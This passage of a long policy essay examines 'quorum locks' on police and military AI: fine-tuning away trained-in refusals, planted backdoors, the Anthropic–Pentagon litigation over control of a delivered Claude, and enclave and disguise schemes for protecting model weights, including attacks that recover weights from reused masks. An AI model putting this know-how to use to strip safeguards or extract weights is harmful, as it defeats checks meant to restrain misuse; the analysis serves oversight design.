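A developer might instead build the check into the model by training it to refuse orders against peaceful protesters or to act only with a court's approval. Every copy, including a stolen one, would then carry the restriction. But the restriction is stored in the weights, like everything else the model has learned, so fine-tuning can change it.

Meta had built few restrictions into the first LLaMA, so it was not a test of this. In the senators' example, ChatGPT would refuse to write a note in which someone pretends to be the reader's son and asks for money, but LLaMA complied. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* reports more recent guidance from Microsoft and NVIDIA on models that do have safeguards. The two companies warn that organisations with the weights can alter or remove a model's safety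 behaviour. Fine-tuning a model, merging it with another or compressing it can weaken its protections without reducing its performance on tasks.

The main problem for a police or military model is that it can keep its performance after the restriction is removed. A restriction would be a strong deterrent if removing it also ruined the model, but the guidance gives no reason to expect that. The guidance describes what can happen, not how often, and some restrictions will resist longer than others. Still, a government with a data centre and a few capable engineers can make many attempts.

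Developers can make some restrictions harder to undo by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. Anyone with a copy then has to train the model on the missing subject, which takes more data and effort than removing its refusals on a subject it has already learned. This works for knowledge that lawful users can do without, such as how to make a pathogen more dangerous. But a police model has to be able to direct patrols and control crowds to do its legitimate job. Leaving out training data can't restrict whose orders it follows, because it needs the same skills whoever gives them.

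A cleverer version would hide the restriction. Help Net Security reports that Pillar Security and Fujitsu planted a lasting backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input, by changing about 0.02% of a model's weights. Microsoft and NVIDIA caution that testing a model's behaviour cannot establish what a model file really is. A thief might therefore worry that a secret signal would disable a stolen model, but could retrain the model before relying on it, and nobody can promise that the backdoor would survive. Anyone who knew the signal would also have secret power over a lawfully run police force, which is close to the danger that the quorum is meant to prevent.

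Trained-in restrictions are still worth having alongside a lock, because they bind users who can give the model orders but cannot access its weights. That should include most officers in a police force. To remove the restrictions, the leader needs engineers, who may refuse or tell others. Once the leader has both the weights and willing engineers, the restrictions last only until the engineers train them away.

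### What the copier still lacks

The best evidence that having a model's weights falls far short of commanding a robot army comes from China. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024) describes a paper by six researchers, some from institutes under the Chinese army's main research academy. They had fine-tuned an early Llama model with 13 billion weights, which Meta had made public, into a military assistant called ChatBIT. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but the company had few ways to enforce it.

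The researchers had the weights, the expertise and ties to a powerful state. They described a tool for gathering intelligence and answering questions, fine-tuned on only 100,000 military dialogue records. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, doubted that so little data could have added much. The researchers mentioned command decision-making as something to explore later, and Pomfret and Pang could not establish whether anyone had put the tool into service. Meta, quoted by Fortune (2024), dismissed the model as a "single, and outdated, version" that was irrelevant to global competition.

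Meta had an interest in saying so, but the argument has substance. Anyone who copies the weights needs processors, software that connects the model to weapons, people to maintain both, and a way to keep up with newer models.

A government could obtain the processors needed to run a large model. Compressed to 1 byte per weight, Llama 3 405B takes up 405 gigabytes. It fits on one of Meta's eight-chip servers, which has 640 gigabytes of memory, and leaves 235 for working data. At 2 bytes per weight, it needs two servers. A model with two trillion weights needs four at 1 byte each. These are the minimums for running one copy, and directing a whole police force would take many more servers. Needing that many could stop a criminal gang, but a government that already runs the model lawfully has them in place. Smaller models can run without a data centre. Willison (2026) runs Qwen 3.8 27B, an open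 model with 27 billion weights, on a laptop.

The connecting software is a more serious obstacle. A language model produces text, and other programs have to turn that text into commands a drone will accept and feed back camera images, positions and battery levels. The drones can also be set to reject any order that lacks a valid digital signature. A thief who has only the weights would have to build or steal the software and obtain the signing keys. A defence ministry would already have both, because it needs them for lawful operations. Splitting control of the keys among several bodies could restore part of the check, but only if the ministry's engineers could not replace the drones' software.

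Maintenance brings back some of the dependence on people that AI was supposed to remove. Robots break down, radio links fail, and a model that has worked well for a year can fail in a new situation. Technicians can refuse to repair the machines, just as soldiers can refuse to fire. But a fleet may need far fewer technicians than the soldiers it replaces, and a leader can choose and watch a small group more closely than an army.

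### Whether an ageing copy is good enough

The weights in a copied file do not degrade. A model that can plan a patrol route today can plan the same route in five years. It becomes outdated only relative to newer models and the people who oppose it, so how outdated it is depends on who those people are.

A government that used the copy against another advanced state would be at a disadvantage fairly soon, because its opponent would have newer models for finding software flaws, jamming communications and predicting the drones' movements. The government could fine-tune the old model, but could not expect to match a developer that kept training stronger ones.

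Controlling an unarmed crowd requires a much less capable model. People in a crowd don't become faster or harder to recognise each year, so a model good enough to help disperse them stays good enough. Police have already found uses for older models. Pomfret and Pang mention a Chinese paper from June 2024 on using Llama for "intelligence policing", to process large amounts of data and support police decisions. That is desk work, which is very different from directing force on the street, but it didn't require the best model available.

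A short coup also favours whoever copied the model, because it may succeed or fail within days, before a newer model can make any difference. In a long struggle, the copy's age matters more. Protesters could learn which situations confuse the drones, and army units that stayed loyal to the constitution could use better models against the drones. The regime would depend on engineers' cooperation to correct these weaknesses for as long as the resistance kept finding new ones.

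A regime might also replace the stolen copy with a model it could download legally. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Meta planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market. It also described open models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot as uncomfortably close to the American frontier. If open models keep improving at this pace, a regime could replace an old copy without needing the developer of the stolen model.

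The same trend weakens the case for the lock itself. Once a public model is good enough to direct a police force, someone trying to seize power does not need to steal a locked one. The lock can restrain them only while the locked model can do something important that public models cannot. That period could still cover the years in which states first hand police and military work to AI, but its length depends on what other developers publish, which the key holders do not control.

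## Claude and o3 on classified networks: control after delivery

Meta lost control of LLaMA against its wishes, but governments usually get models by agreement, which gives the developer time to decide how much control to keep. Two American companies have delivered models to classified networks, which are closed networks that carry state secrets. OpenAI supplied its reasoning model o3 to Los Alamos, a nuclear weapons laboratory, and Anthropic supplied Claude to the Pentagon. The Claude delivery led to two lawsuits, which produced sworn evidence about what a supplier can still do to a model once a customer is running it.

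### o3 at Los Alamos

OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the US National Laboratories* set out the plan for the first delivery. OpenAI and Microsoft would put o1 or a related model on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for researchers from three national laboratories to share. On 28 August 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that Venado was running o3 on a classified network. The laboratory planned to use the machine for national security research, such as studying how plutonium ages.

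Venado has 2,560 of NVIDIA's Grace Hopper chips. While o3 runs, its weights are in plaintext somewhere inside this machine. The laboratory controls the machine, but an enclave or similar protection may keep its staff from reading the weights. The laboratory's announcement does not mention who can read the weights or whether OpenAI could switch the model off. *NNSA's Los Alamos National Laboratory launches frontier AI models on the Venado* (2025), a near-identical announcement from the National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the laboratory, does not mention either point. Other US government supercomputers could presumably run a copy of o3, but only if someone could read the weights and take them off Venado.

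### What Anthropic could do to a delivered Claude

Much more is known about Claude. Scientific American reported that Anthropic made it available in late 2024 on a platform run by the defence contractor Palantir, for information classified up to "secret". From March 2025, the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, also through partners' platforms.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how Anthropic protects the commercial Claude and how much of that protection remained on Claude Gov. On the commercial service, automatic safeguards look for harmful activity and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has a monitor that gives prompts a risk score, but it cannot intervene and Anthropic cannot see the scores. A usage policy prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance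 of Americans, but only by contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and no direct way of checking compliance. Training was the only protection that could affect Claude Gov's answers.

In March 2026, Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's public sector business, wrote in a sworn declaration that "Anthropic does not maintain any back door or remote 'kill switch'" (quoted in AI News' *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War*, 2026). He added that Anthropic's staff could not log in to a Pentagon system to make changes. Newsday reported that in April the company told a federal appeals court, in a 96-page filing, that it could not manipulate Claude once the model was on classified military networks.

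Anthropic cannot patch a Claude model after delivery. It has to train a new model to replace the old one completely, and the old one stays unchanged until then. The Pentagon and outside cloud providers test each new model before the Pentagon approves it for use. They give it realistic prompts and compare its behaviour with a baseline and with people's answers. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests.

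Anthropic had an interest in appearing harmless, so the government's response is better evidence. The Pentagon was well placed to find a hidden connection to its own networks but offered no evidence of one. By August, it had dropped the claim that Anthropic could reach a deployed model.

The case is good evidence that the supplier had no veto over a running model, but it doesn't show how easily the customer could have copied the weights. Anthropic handed Claude to the Pentagon or to a main contractor, and the dispute was not about whether either of them could read or copy the weights. They may have received a plaintext file, or an encrypted one that only a protected machine could open.

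### How a contract term became a "veto"

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous killing and mass surveillance. According to Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, Anthropic's leaders suggested in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. Michael later described this as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". The judge in California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on operations beyond the usage policy.

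On 24 February 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon's other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department. Three days later, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. In early March, Hegseth formally declared the company a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers that might compromise national security systems. In a supporting memo, Michael warned that Anthropic might try to disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation.

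The Pentagon regarded the supplier's rule as a veto, even though the supplier could not enforce it on a running system and exceptions were to be handled by a telephone call. Such a rule is a far weaker check than a quorum lock.

### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had used two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond. The law in her case covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. Lin read it as aimed at covert acts, not openly stated contract terms. She also noted that the Pentagon decides when to install a new version, and that it had offered no evidence that its tests would miss a flaw introduced by Anthropic.

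On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled two to one for the government under the other law. That law covers "any person" who may "otherwise manipulate" a product, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that the law does not require a bad motive. The majority had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" but considered them irrelevant, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

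The majority's reasoning did not depend on Anthropic having a kill switch. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Katsas as writing that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". The Pentagon could therefore reasonably worry that a "critical defense system" using Claude might "fail to engage". This is consistent with the California court's finding that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its policy. That finding concerned the period after delivery, when Anthropic can only rely on the contract. The D.C. Circuit was considering the period before delivery, when Anthropic can train the next model to refuse whatever the contract forbids, and that refusal will then work without any action by the company.

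The evidence that Anthropic would do this to obstruct the Pentagon was weak. The majority pointed to cases in which Claude had refused government users' requests. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) also mentions a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation. In the best-documented refusals, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the military operation.

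The majority's argument about updates was stronger. The government had given up its claim about deployed models, but *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a critical analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the court found it enough that Anthropic trained Claude and could in theory supply altered versions. The Pentagon's tests reduce this risk but can't remove it, because they might never activate a hidden trigger. Every supplier's models carry the same risk, which is why Lin did not accept it as a reason to single out Anthropic.

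Fine-tuning can remove a refusal, so the majority's worry may suggest that the Pentagon could not alter the weights itself. The Pentagon might still have had the files but lacked the contractual right or the engineers to retrain them.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that this law does not cover a supplier that enforces its limits in an "honest and upfront" way, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). In her view, Congress wanted to stop sabotage by foreign adversaries, and the majority had left contractors to either accept the secretary's demands or be labeled national security threats.

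On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), so the dispute over the second law was still open then.

### Withholding the next version

A supplier without a kill switch still decides whether to deliver the next model. To see how much control this gives a quorum, suppose a defence ministry receives a new version every six months, starting in month 0. In month 20, when the ministry is running the version from month 18, the key holders learn that it is using the model against peaceful protesters.

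| What the quorum must approve | What it can still stop | What the ministry keeps |
|---|---|---|
| The first delivery | Nothing | The month-18 version, and any later one that the developer sends |
| Each new version | The month-24 version and all later ones | The month-18 version |
| Continued use of the running model | Any further use, if the lock works | Nothing that it can run alone |

A quorum that approves only the first delivery votes once, when it knows least about how the ministry will behave. If it must approve each version, it votes again every six months and can examine the ministry's conduct so far. But a refusal in month 24 could not prevent a coup in month 21, and it would only stop the ministry's model from improving.

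Refusing an update can also do harm. The month-24 version may correct a fault that makes drones mistake farm tools for rifles, or fix a security flaw that a foreign intelligence service has found. The holders would then have to choose between improving a dangerous operator's model and leaving a known fault in use.

How much pressure they can apply depends on how badly the operator wants the next version. The Pentagon dispute offers some evidence that an operator can badly want a new model even after publicly rejecting its supplier. A month after the government declared Anthropic a security threat, the company announced Mythos, which it offered to partners for defensive cybersecurity work. The White House was soon discussing collaboration, and news reports cited in Lin's order said the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was already deploying the model.

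Competition weakens the leverage that comes from controlling updates. After the Pentagon cancelled its $200 million contract with Anthropic, it made a deal with OpenAI. A quorum that controls only one developer's updates could lose its influence in the same way, unless that developer is well ahead of its rivals. Requiring approval for each version would restrain an operator much more if the same rule covered every suitable supplier.

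A government can also try to force delivery. At the February meeting, Hegseth warned that he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without its restrictions. He did not carry out the threat. Splitting the key among several countries would make such an order harder to enforce, provided the developer had no unencrypted copy of the weights to hand over.

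Another weakness of updates as a means of control is that the operator has to agree to install them. Suppose the holders wanted a new version that refused to target civilians. The Pentagon's procedure gives the customer the final decision, so a ministry with the same procedure could test the new version, dislike the refusals and keep the old one.

This bargaining would not affect the version already in service. If Anthropic had wanted to withdraw Claude on 27 February, it could only have asked the Pentagon or its contractors to delete it. Anthropic never tried to withdraw it. The company had promised to keep its models available on its proposed terms for as long as required, and Hegseth ordered it to continue its services during the phase-out. We therefore know that the supplier had no technical means of withdrawal, but not how the customer would have answered a request to delete the model.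 If the licence expired automatically, the supplier could withdraw a model by withholding renewal, as long as the operator's own machines enforced the expiry.

### Certainty against the power to block

The military's first argument against a standing veto is that it could delay lawful missions. A commander who relies on Claude to help intercept a missile needs it to work at once and has no time to persuade outsiders. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement from a think tank that backed the Pentagon, objects to the "operational uncertainty" created when a supplier reserves control over lawful military uses.

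That uncertainty would exist even if every key holder wanted to help. If each holder in a six-of-nine quorum had a 90% chance of responding in time, independently of the others, the lock would block about 0.8% of approved requests. If jamming or a cyberattack cut each holder's chance to 70%, it would block 27%. A real attack could be worse, because one damaged network could cut off several holders at once. An enemy might find it easier to cut off or kill the holders than to shoot down the drones.

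Advocates of shared control want outsiders to be able to stop a mission because they worry that a leader could issue an unlawful order and call it lawful. A promise to permit "all lawful uses" doesn't protect against this if the same leader decides what the law allows. Human armies have never offered complete certainty that orders will be carried out either, since soldiers can refuse them.

Both sides' fears are reasonable, and no lock design can fully resolve both. Someone has to judge whether an order is lawful, because a lock can't. If the operator judges, the lock provides no check, but if the key holders judge, they will sometimes block a lawful mission through caution, error or politics, and people may die. Soldiers have a narrower power than these key holders, because they have a duty to refuse some unlawful orders but no right to refuse lawful ones.

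Nobody in the litigation argued for a standing veto. Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier. The courts were therefore not asked whether judges, legislators or allied governments should be able to stop a running model. Some objections to Anthropic would not apply to these groups. Legislators, for example, are not the "unelected tech executives" Hegseth complained of. But the appeals court might not want judges to have this power. When it refused in April to suspend the exclusion, it was wary of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war.

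The September ruling would also make it difficult for an American supplier to impose a veto. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic's rehearing request quotes the majority as reading "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control". A lock that lets outsiders stop the model looks like control in that sense, even if their motives are good. The law allows the secretary to exclude such a product but does not require it, so the Pentagon could still accept one if it wanted to. Congress could also require a lock by statute. Otherwise, the majority left it to the president and the secretary of war to weigh the risks, and in the coup scenario they are among the people the lock should restrain.

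An operator can also turn quickly against restrictions it once accepted. The Pentagon used Claude for months under the two restrictions that it later called a threat. While those restrictions were in force, it gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and signed an agreement worth up to $200 million. A ministry that accepts a lock might likewise demand its removal when a war begins or a new minister arrives. If the ministry can remove the lock itself, its earlier consent will do little to keep the lock in place.

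This evidence suggests that the Pentagon would be unlikely to accept a lock that remains in force after delivery while another supplier offers a comparable model without one. A law-abiding military also wants weapons that always work, so a refusal would not mean that the Pentagon intended to seize power. Agreement seems more likely for uses that leave time to consult the quorum, such as deploying police robots at a planned demonstration, than for missile defence. Advocates could first propose a lock only for domestic policing, but the quorum would then have no control over the army's models, and a leader could send the army into the streets. The holders can best insist on wider terms before the first delivery, when the operator has no earlier version to fall back on.

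## Encrypted models on phones and other devices

The o3 delivery put the weights on one supercomputer inside a guarded laboratory. Each drone or police robot instead carries its own copy of the weights out of the building. A phone app with a model inside also puts a copy on every phone it is installed on. Because anyone can download and inspect these apps, researchers have been able to measure how well developers protect the models.

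### What researchers found in 46,753 apps

*Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) searched 46,753 Android apps for AI models. The sample included 12,711 apps that Google Play listed as new or trending and 34,042 recently updated apps from two Chinese stores. The study's software looked for AI code libraries and model files, and identified 1,468 apps that ran a model on the phone. It then used entropy, a measure of unpredictability, to check whether each model file looked encrypted. Encrypted data is almost random, so its entropy is close to the maximum of 8 bits per byte, while unencrypted model files mostly scored between 3.5 and 7.5.

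In 602 of the apps (41%), the developers had not encrypted their models, so anyone could copy them from the installation file. Encryption was rarest on Google Play, where only 26% of the apps with models encrypted them.

The encrypted apps are the better comparison for a quorum lock. Sun and colleagues tried to run 82 of them on phones they controlled, using widely available tools to look for the decrypted model in memory. They could start the AI function in only 29, because many of the others would not install or required a local bank account or telephone number. They recovered a working model from 18 of the 29. (The paper gives this share as 66%, but 18 of 29 is 62%.) Other apps used the same models with the same protection, so the 18 recoveries exposed models in 347 apps, or 43% of all the encrypted apps.

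Sun and colleagues favoured widely shared models when choosing the Chinese apps, so their success rate of 18 out of 29 is not a reliable estimate for encrypted apps in general. They also deliberately kept their tools simple, and a more skilled attacker might have recovered some of the 11 models they missed. One loan app encrypted its models twice, but the researchers still found them in memory. They warned 12 large companies. Five replied, including one that was waiting for hardware that could protect its models.

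These figures are old, and developers may have improved since. The models were also tiny by current standards, at 20 megabytes or less, and did jobs such as recognising faces and reading identity cards. But the cause of the failures has not changed. A phone has to decrypt a model to run it, and the phone's owner can control the memory that holds the decrypted model.

### The owner of a drone controls its computer

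In the coup scenario, the defence ministry owns the drones, just as the researchers controlled their phones. It can open a drone, replace its operating system and try again on another drone if the first attempt fails. An enemy who shoots one down can do the same. Keeping the model on a distant server would avoid this, but Saini, Jiang and Liu point out in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) that self-driving vehicles and robots need answers immediately and at all times.

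A large fleet gives a copier many chances. Suppose each of 10,000 drones has a 1 in 10,000 chance of giving up its weights, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.9999^10,000 ≈ 63%.

In practice the chances are not independent, because a method that works on one drone will probably work on every drone of the same type. Limits on outgoing data are also much less useful here than in a data centre. At 1 megabit per second, a 20-megabyte model takes under three minutes to send, and the owner can plug in a cable instead.

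### Putting the whole model in the device's enclave

Many phone and drone processors include an enclave technology called Arm TrustZone. It divides the processor's time between a normal mode, which runs the operating system, and a secure mode with memory that the operating system cannot read. In *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs*, Vandenberghe, Gunn and colleagues (2026) ran an entire model in the secure mode of an NVIDIA Jetson AGX Orin, a small computer for robots and similar machines.

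In this design, the supplier burns a secret key into the chip's fuses, which are write-once memory that only the secure mode can read. The supplier then encrypts and signs the model. When the device starts, software in the secure mode checks the signature, derives the decryption key from the secret in the fuses, and decrypts the model. Someone who takes over the operating system can copy or delete the encrypted file but cannot read the weights.

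The researchers timed MobileNetV2, an image-recognition network of about 14 megabytes. It took 6% longer in the secure mode than with the same software in the normal mode. Both runs used WebAssembly, a translation layer that let the researchers move the model into the enclave without rewriting it. But the protected model took about twice as long as a version compiled directly for the processor and run in the normal mode.

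Most of that delay seems to come from the translation layer. On a set of numerical test programs, the secure mode added less than 3% to the running time, while the translation layer, running in that mode, added about 22%. A developer who rewrote the model for the enclave might therefore avoid most of the delay. The researchers could not test this with MobileNetV2, because the directly compiled version was too large for the secure mode to load.

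Memory is the more serious limit. Saini and colleagues give 16 to 64 megabytes as the usual memory for TrustZone. The smallest LLaMA, compressed to run on a phone, takes up 4 gigabytes, more than 60 times the upper figure. The software that Vandenberghe and colleagues used also cannot run a model on several processor cores at once, and their design cannot use the GPU. An enclave of this kind could protect a small network that recognises objects, but not a language model that plans a police operation.

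The design also assumes an attacker who works through software. Vandenberghe and colleagues exclude attacks that need invasive access to the hardware, and assume nobody interferes while the supplier prepares the device. These assumptions are fair for a thief who breaks into a phone over the internet, but a ministry has laboratories and thousands of identical units to practise on, and it may prepare the devices itself.

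The ministry might not need a laboratory if it holds the supplier's signing key. It could use that key to approve a new secure-mode program that writes the decrypted weights to ordinary memory. So a quorum would have to control the signing key as well as the decryption key.

### Disguised weights on the fast processor

More than half of the AI apps in the phone study used the phone's GPU, which TrustZone normally leaves outside the secure mode. *Amulet* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system designed to keep both the GPU's speed and the enclave's secrecy. The system disguises the weights inside the enclave and leaves the disguised version in ordinary memory. The GPU calculates with the disguised weights and inputs, and the enclave needs only enough secret information to disguise each input and recover the result.

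The earlier sum, 3 × 5 − 2 × 4 = 7, shows how this can work. The weights are 3 and −2, and the inputs are 5 and 4. The enclave mixes the inputs according to a secret recipe:

2 × 5 + 4 = 14 and 5 + 4 = 9.

It has already applied the reverse recipe to the weights, which turns 3 and −2 into 5 and −7. The GPU multiplies the disguised numbers and gets the right answer:

14 × 5 + 9 × (−7) = 7.

The recipe can be written as a matrix Q with rows (2, 1) and (1, 1). The enclave multiplies the inputs X by Q to get XQ, and the weights W by the inverse of Q to get Q⁻¹W, where Q⁻¹ has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2). When the GPU multiplies these results, Q and Q⁻¹ cancel, so XQ × Q⁻¹W = XW.

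The enclave can hide the answer as well. If it triples the disguised weights to 15 and −21, the GPU gets 21, and only someone who knows about the tripling can recover the 7. In a full network, a second secret matrix replaces the tripling. The next layer's weights contain the inverse of that matrix, so one layer's disguised output can serve as the next layer's input. The enclave has to act only at the start and end of each request.

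Between these multiplications, networks apply other operations that do not work on mixed numbers. One common operation, ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero. For ReLU, Amulet switches from mixing the numbers to shuffling them, which keeps their order secret while ReLU works on each one separately. Amulet also multiplies the numbers by random positive factors to hide their real sizes.

The recipe alone would not be enough, since the drone's owner knows what its camera sees and could compare the real inputs with the disguised ones. Amulet therefore also subtracts random numbers from the inputs. Suppose the enclave subtracts 1 from the first input and 2 from the second, leaving 4 and 2. The recipe turns these into 10 and 6, and the GPU computes

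10 × 15 + 6 × (−21) = 24.

The subtracted numbers would have contributed 1 × 3 + 2 × (−2) = −1 to the original sum, or −3 after tripling. The enclave calculates this correction in advance, and adding it gives 21 again. Amulet draws new random numbers for each request and also multiplies the inputs by another random matrix that changes each time.

Mao and colleagues tested Amulet on 12 networks, using a laptop with an Intel enclave and an NVIDIA GPU. The largest was GPT-2 XL, the 2019 language model also used in the enclave training experiments. Running a network with Amulet took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as running it unprotected on the GPU, but was 8 to 9 times faster than running it entirely in the enclave. The answers stayed the same on every classification test. The largest image network they measured grew from 223 to 677 megabytes when stored.

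These timings leave out the preparation of new random material, which the device can do while idle. For ResNet-18, a small image network, preparation takes 6 milliseconds per request. A drone analysing 30 images a second would spend 0.18 seconds of every second on it, which looks manageable. For the smallest GPT-2, preparation takes 0.72 seconds per request, and a drone in constant use would have little idle time for it.

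Mao and colleagues also offer a proof that someone who watches the disguised calculation learns nothing about the weights. The proof holds only if the enclave is intact and every request uses fresh random material, and it does not cover an attacker who trains an imitation on the model's answers. Several older disguises have failed, which is another reason for caution. Attackers undid some of them by comparing the disguised weights with those of similar public models.

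### Secrets that a device uses twice

Fresh random material takes time to prepare, so designers are tempted to make a small supply and reuse it. In the small example, reuse reveals the recipe. Suppose the enclave again subtracts 1 and 2, but the inputs are now 6 and 4. The GPU receives 12 and 7, instead of the earlier 10 and 6. The owner subtracts the earlier pair from the new one and gets 2 and 1. The random numbers cancel out, leaving the first row of Q, so two requests have revealed half of the recipe.

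Saini and colleagues found a less obvious form of this mistake in systems that protect large language models. These systems store a fixed set of secret masks, for example ten, and combine them in new random proportions for each request. Because every combination is made from the same ten masks, an attacker can learn the pattern they share after slightly more than ten observations and filter it out. Storing more masks, or using a random selection each time, delayed the attack but did not stop it.

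The shortcut exists because the safe method, using fresh masks, was slow in these systems. The enclave has to calculate how each new mask will change the GPU's result, which requires the large multiplication it was supposed to hand over. A protected version of LLaMA-3 8B, a model with 8 billion weights, took 187 seconds to produce its first word fragment with fresh masks, compared with 3.6 seconds with stored ones.

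In a simulation of the protected system, the attack recovered the secrets of one layer of this model in about six minutes. At that speed, all 32 layers would take a little over three hours. The recovered model scored the same as the original on a mathematics test. It ran about 13 times as fast as the protected version, producing 240 word fragments per second instead of 18.

One-time secrets protect a model only if the device uses each of them once. Amulet, which was not among the systems that Saini and colleagues attacked, draws new input masks for every request. But it keeps the same disguise on the weights, so its safety depends on those new masks. A manufacturer could undermine it with a small change, such as reusing masks when the battery is low. Restoring a device to an earlier saved state could have the same effect if its random number generator then repeats its earlier output. As with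 enclave training, auditors who answer to the key holders would have to check for both.

### Updating a model without reopening it

An army will want to fine-tune its models for new terrain or new equipment, and each update is another chance for someone to obtain the unencrypted weights. Updates can also break locks that depend on altered weights. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) presents AdaLoc, a method designed to prevent this.

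AdaLoc selects the 5% of a network's neurons (its basic computing units) with the largest weights, stores those weights in a protected place and sets them to zero in the distributed model. The stored weights act as the key, and putting them back makes the model work again. To update the model, the developer fine-tunes only the key weights, leaving the other 95% of the network unchanged, and sends authorised users a new key.

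Removing so little disables a deep network because the damage builds up from layer to layer. Wang and colleagues derive an upper limit on how much a network's output can vary. Removing the largest 5% of the weights in each layer lowers that limit to at most 95% of its previous value, and the reductions multiply. Over 100 layers, the limit falls to

0.95^100 ≈ 0.6%

of what it was. A network whose output barely varies gives almost the same answer to every input. The derivation assumes a simplified network with random weights, so the experiments are the better evidence.

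In the main experiment, the researchers locked ResNet-152, an image network, and then fine-tuned it for new tasks. They compared AdaLoc with three older locks that did not confine the fine-tuning to the key. The table gives the share of images that each version classified correctly.

| New task | AdaLoc with its key | AdaLoc without its key | AdaLoc after an attacker's retraining | Older locks without their keys |
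|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing, 10 types | 92.6% | 10.0% | 28.3% | 81.7–90.3% |
| Colour photographs, 10 types | 91.3% | 10.0% | 26.6% | 80.1–93.4% |
| Colour photographs, 100 types | 88.9% | 1.0% | 6.1% | 76.3–87.0% |

Without its key, the AdaLoc model did no better than guessing. The older locks had almost stopped working because fine-tuning the whole network had repaired the damage they relied on. Confining the changes to 5% of the weights lowered accuracy for authorised users by up to 3 percentage points on these tasks, though it slightly raised accuracy on the hardest one. The drop was larger on a tweet sentiment test, where one language network's accuracy fell from 74.5% to 66.2%.

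The retraining column shows the best result an attacker achieved with up to 20% of the task's data. A ministry could collect far more, especially for a job its own drones do every day. Wang and colleagues tested only retraining. For other attacks, such as training a second network to imitate the first, they relied on the analysis of an older lock.

The method would help a quorum by keeping updates small. If it worked on the ministry's 140-gigabyte model, a new key would take up about 7 gigabytes. A 1-megabit-per-second link could deliver that in less than 16 hours, compared with 13 days for the whole model. But 7 gigabytes is over 100 times what TrustZone can usually hold, so a drone would need a much larger enclave to keep the key secret.

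AdaLoc is still far from ready for this use. Wang and colleagues tested it on networks that classify images or short texts and left large language models to future work. They also left open how to revoke a leaked key and how to split a key among several parties. A quorum lock requires both.

As with other locks, an update would not undo an earlier leak. Someone who has seen one key can combine it with the unchanged 95% and keep using that version.

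### Units out of contact

Vandenberghe and colleagues stored the secret in the chip because some devices have to start without a connection. The earlier system they built on released its key over a network after checking which software the device was running, so a device with no connection could not start. To work offline, a device has to carry the encrypted weights, the key and the hardware that uses the key to decrypt them.

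The key holders then decide before the drone leaves the base. They cannot withdraw approval from a drone that receives no messages. A scheme that required them to take part in every computation would fail at once, because the drone could not reach them.

Companies that sell AI for phones already charge for this loss of control. Sun and colleagues found that Face++, a face recognition supplier, asked $50,000 to $200,000 a year for a licence that worked offline on any number of devices. The supplier could not tell how many devices were using the model, or which ones. If each device had to identify itself online first, the market price for a model that located facial features was $10,000 for up to 10,000 devices.

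A possible compromise is for the enclave to enforce an expiring licence. A 72-hour licence would let a lawful patrol keep working through three days of jamming, but it would also let a leader use the drones for up to three days after the quorum refused to renew it, which might be long enough for a coup.

Police robots in a city with good radio coverage could use much shorter licences. If each licence lasted an hour, 10,000 robots would need 240,000 renewals a day, far too many for people to review individually. The holders could instead approve the whole fleet once per shift and let a server issue the hourly renewals until they told it to stop. The server would then need protection from the police force, because the licences are meant to restrain that force.

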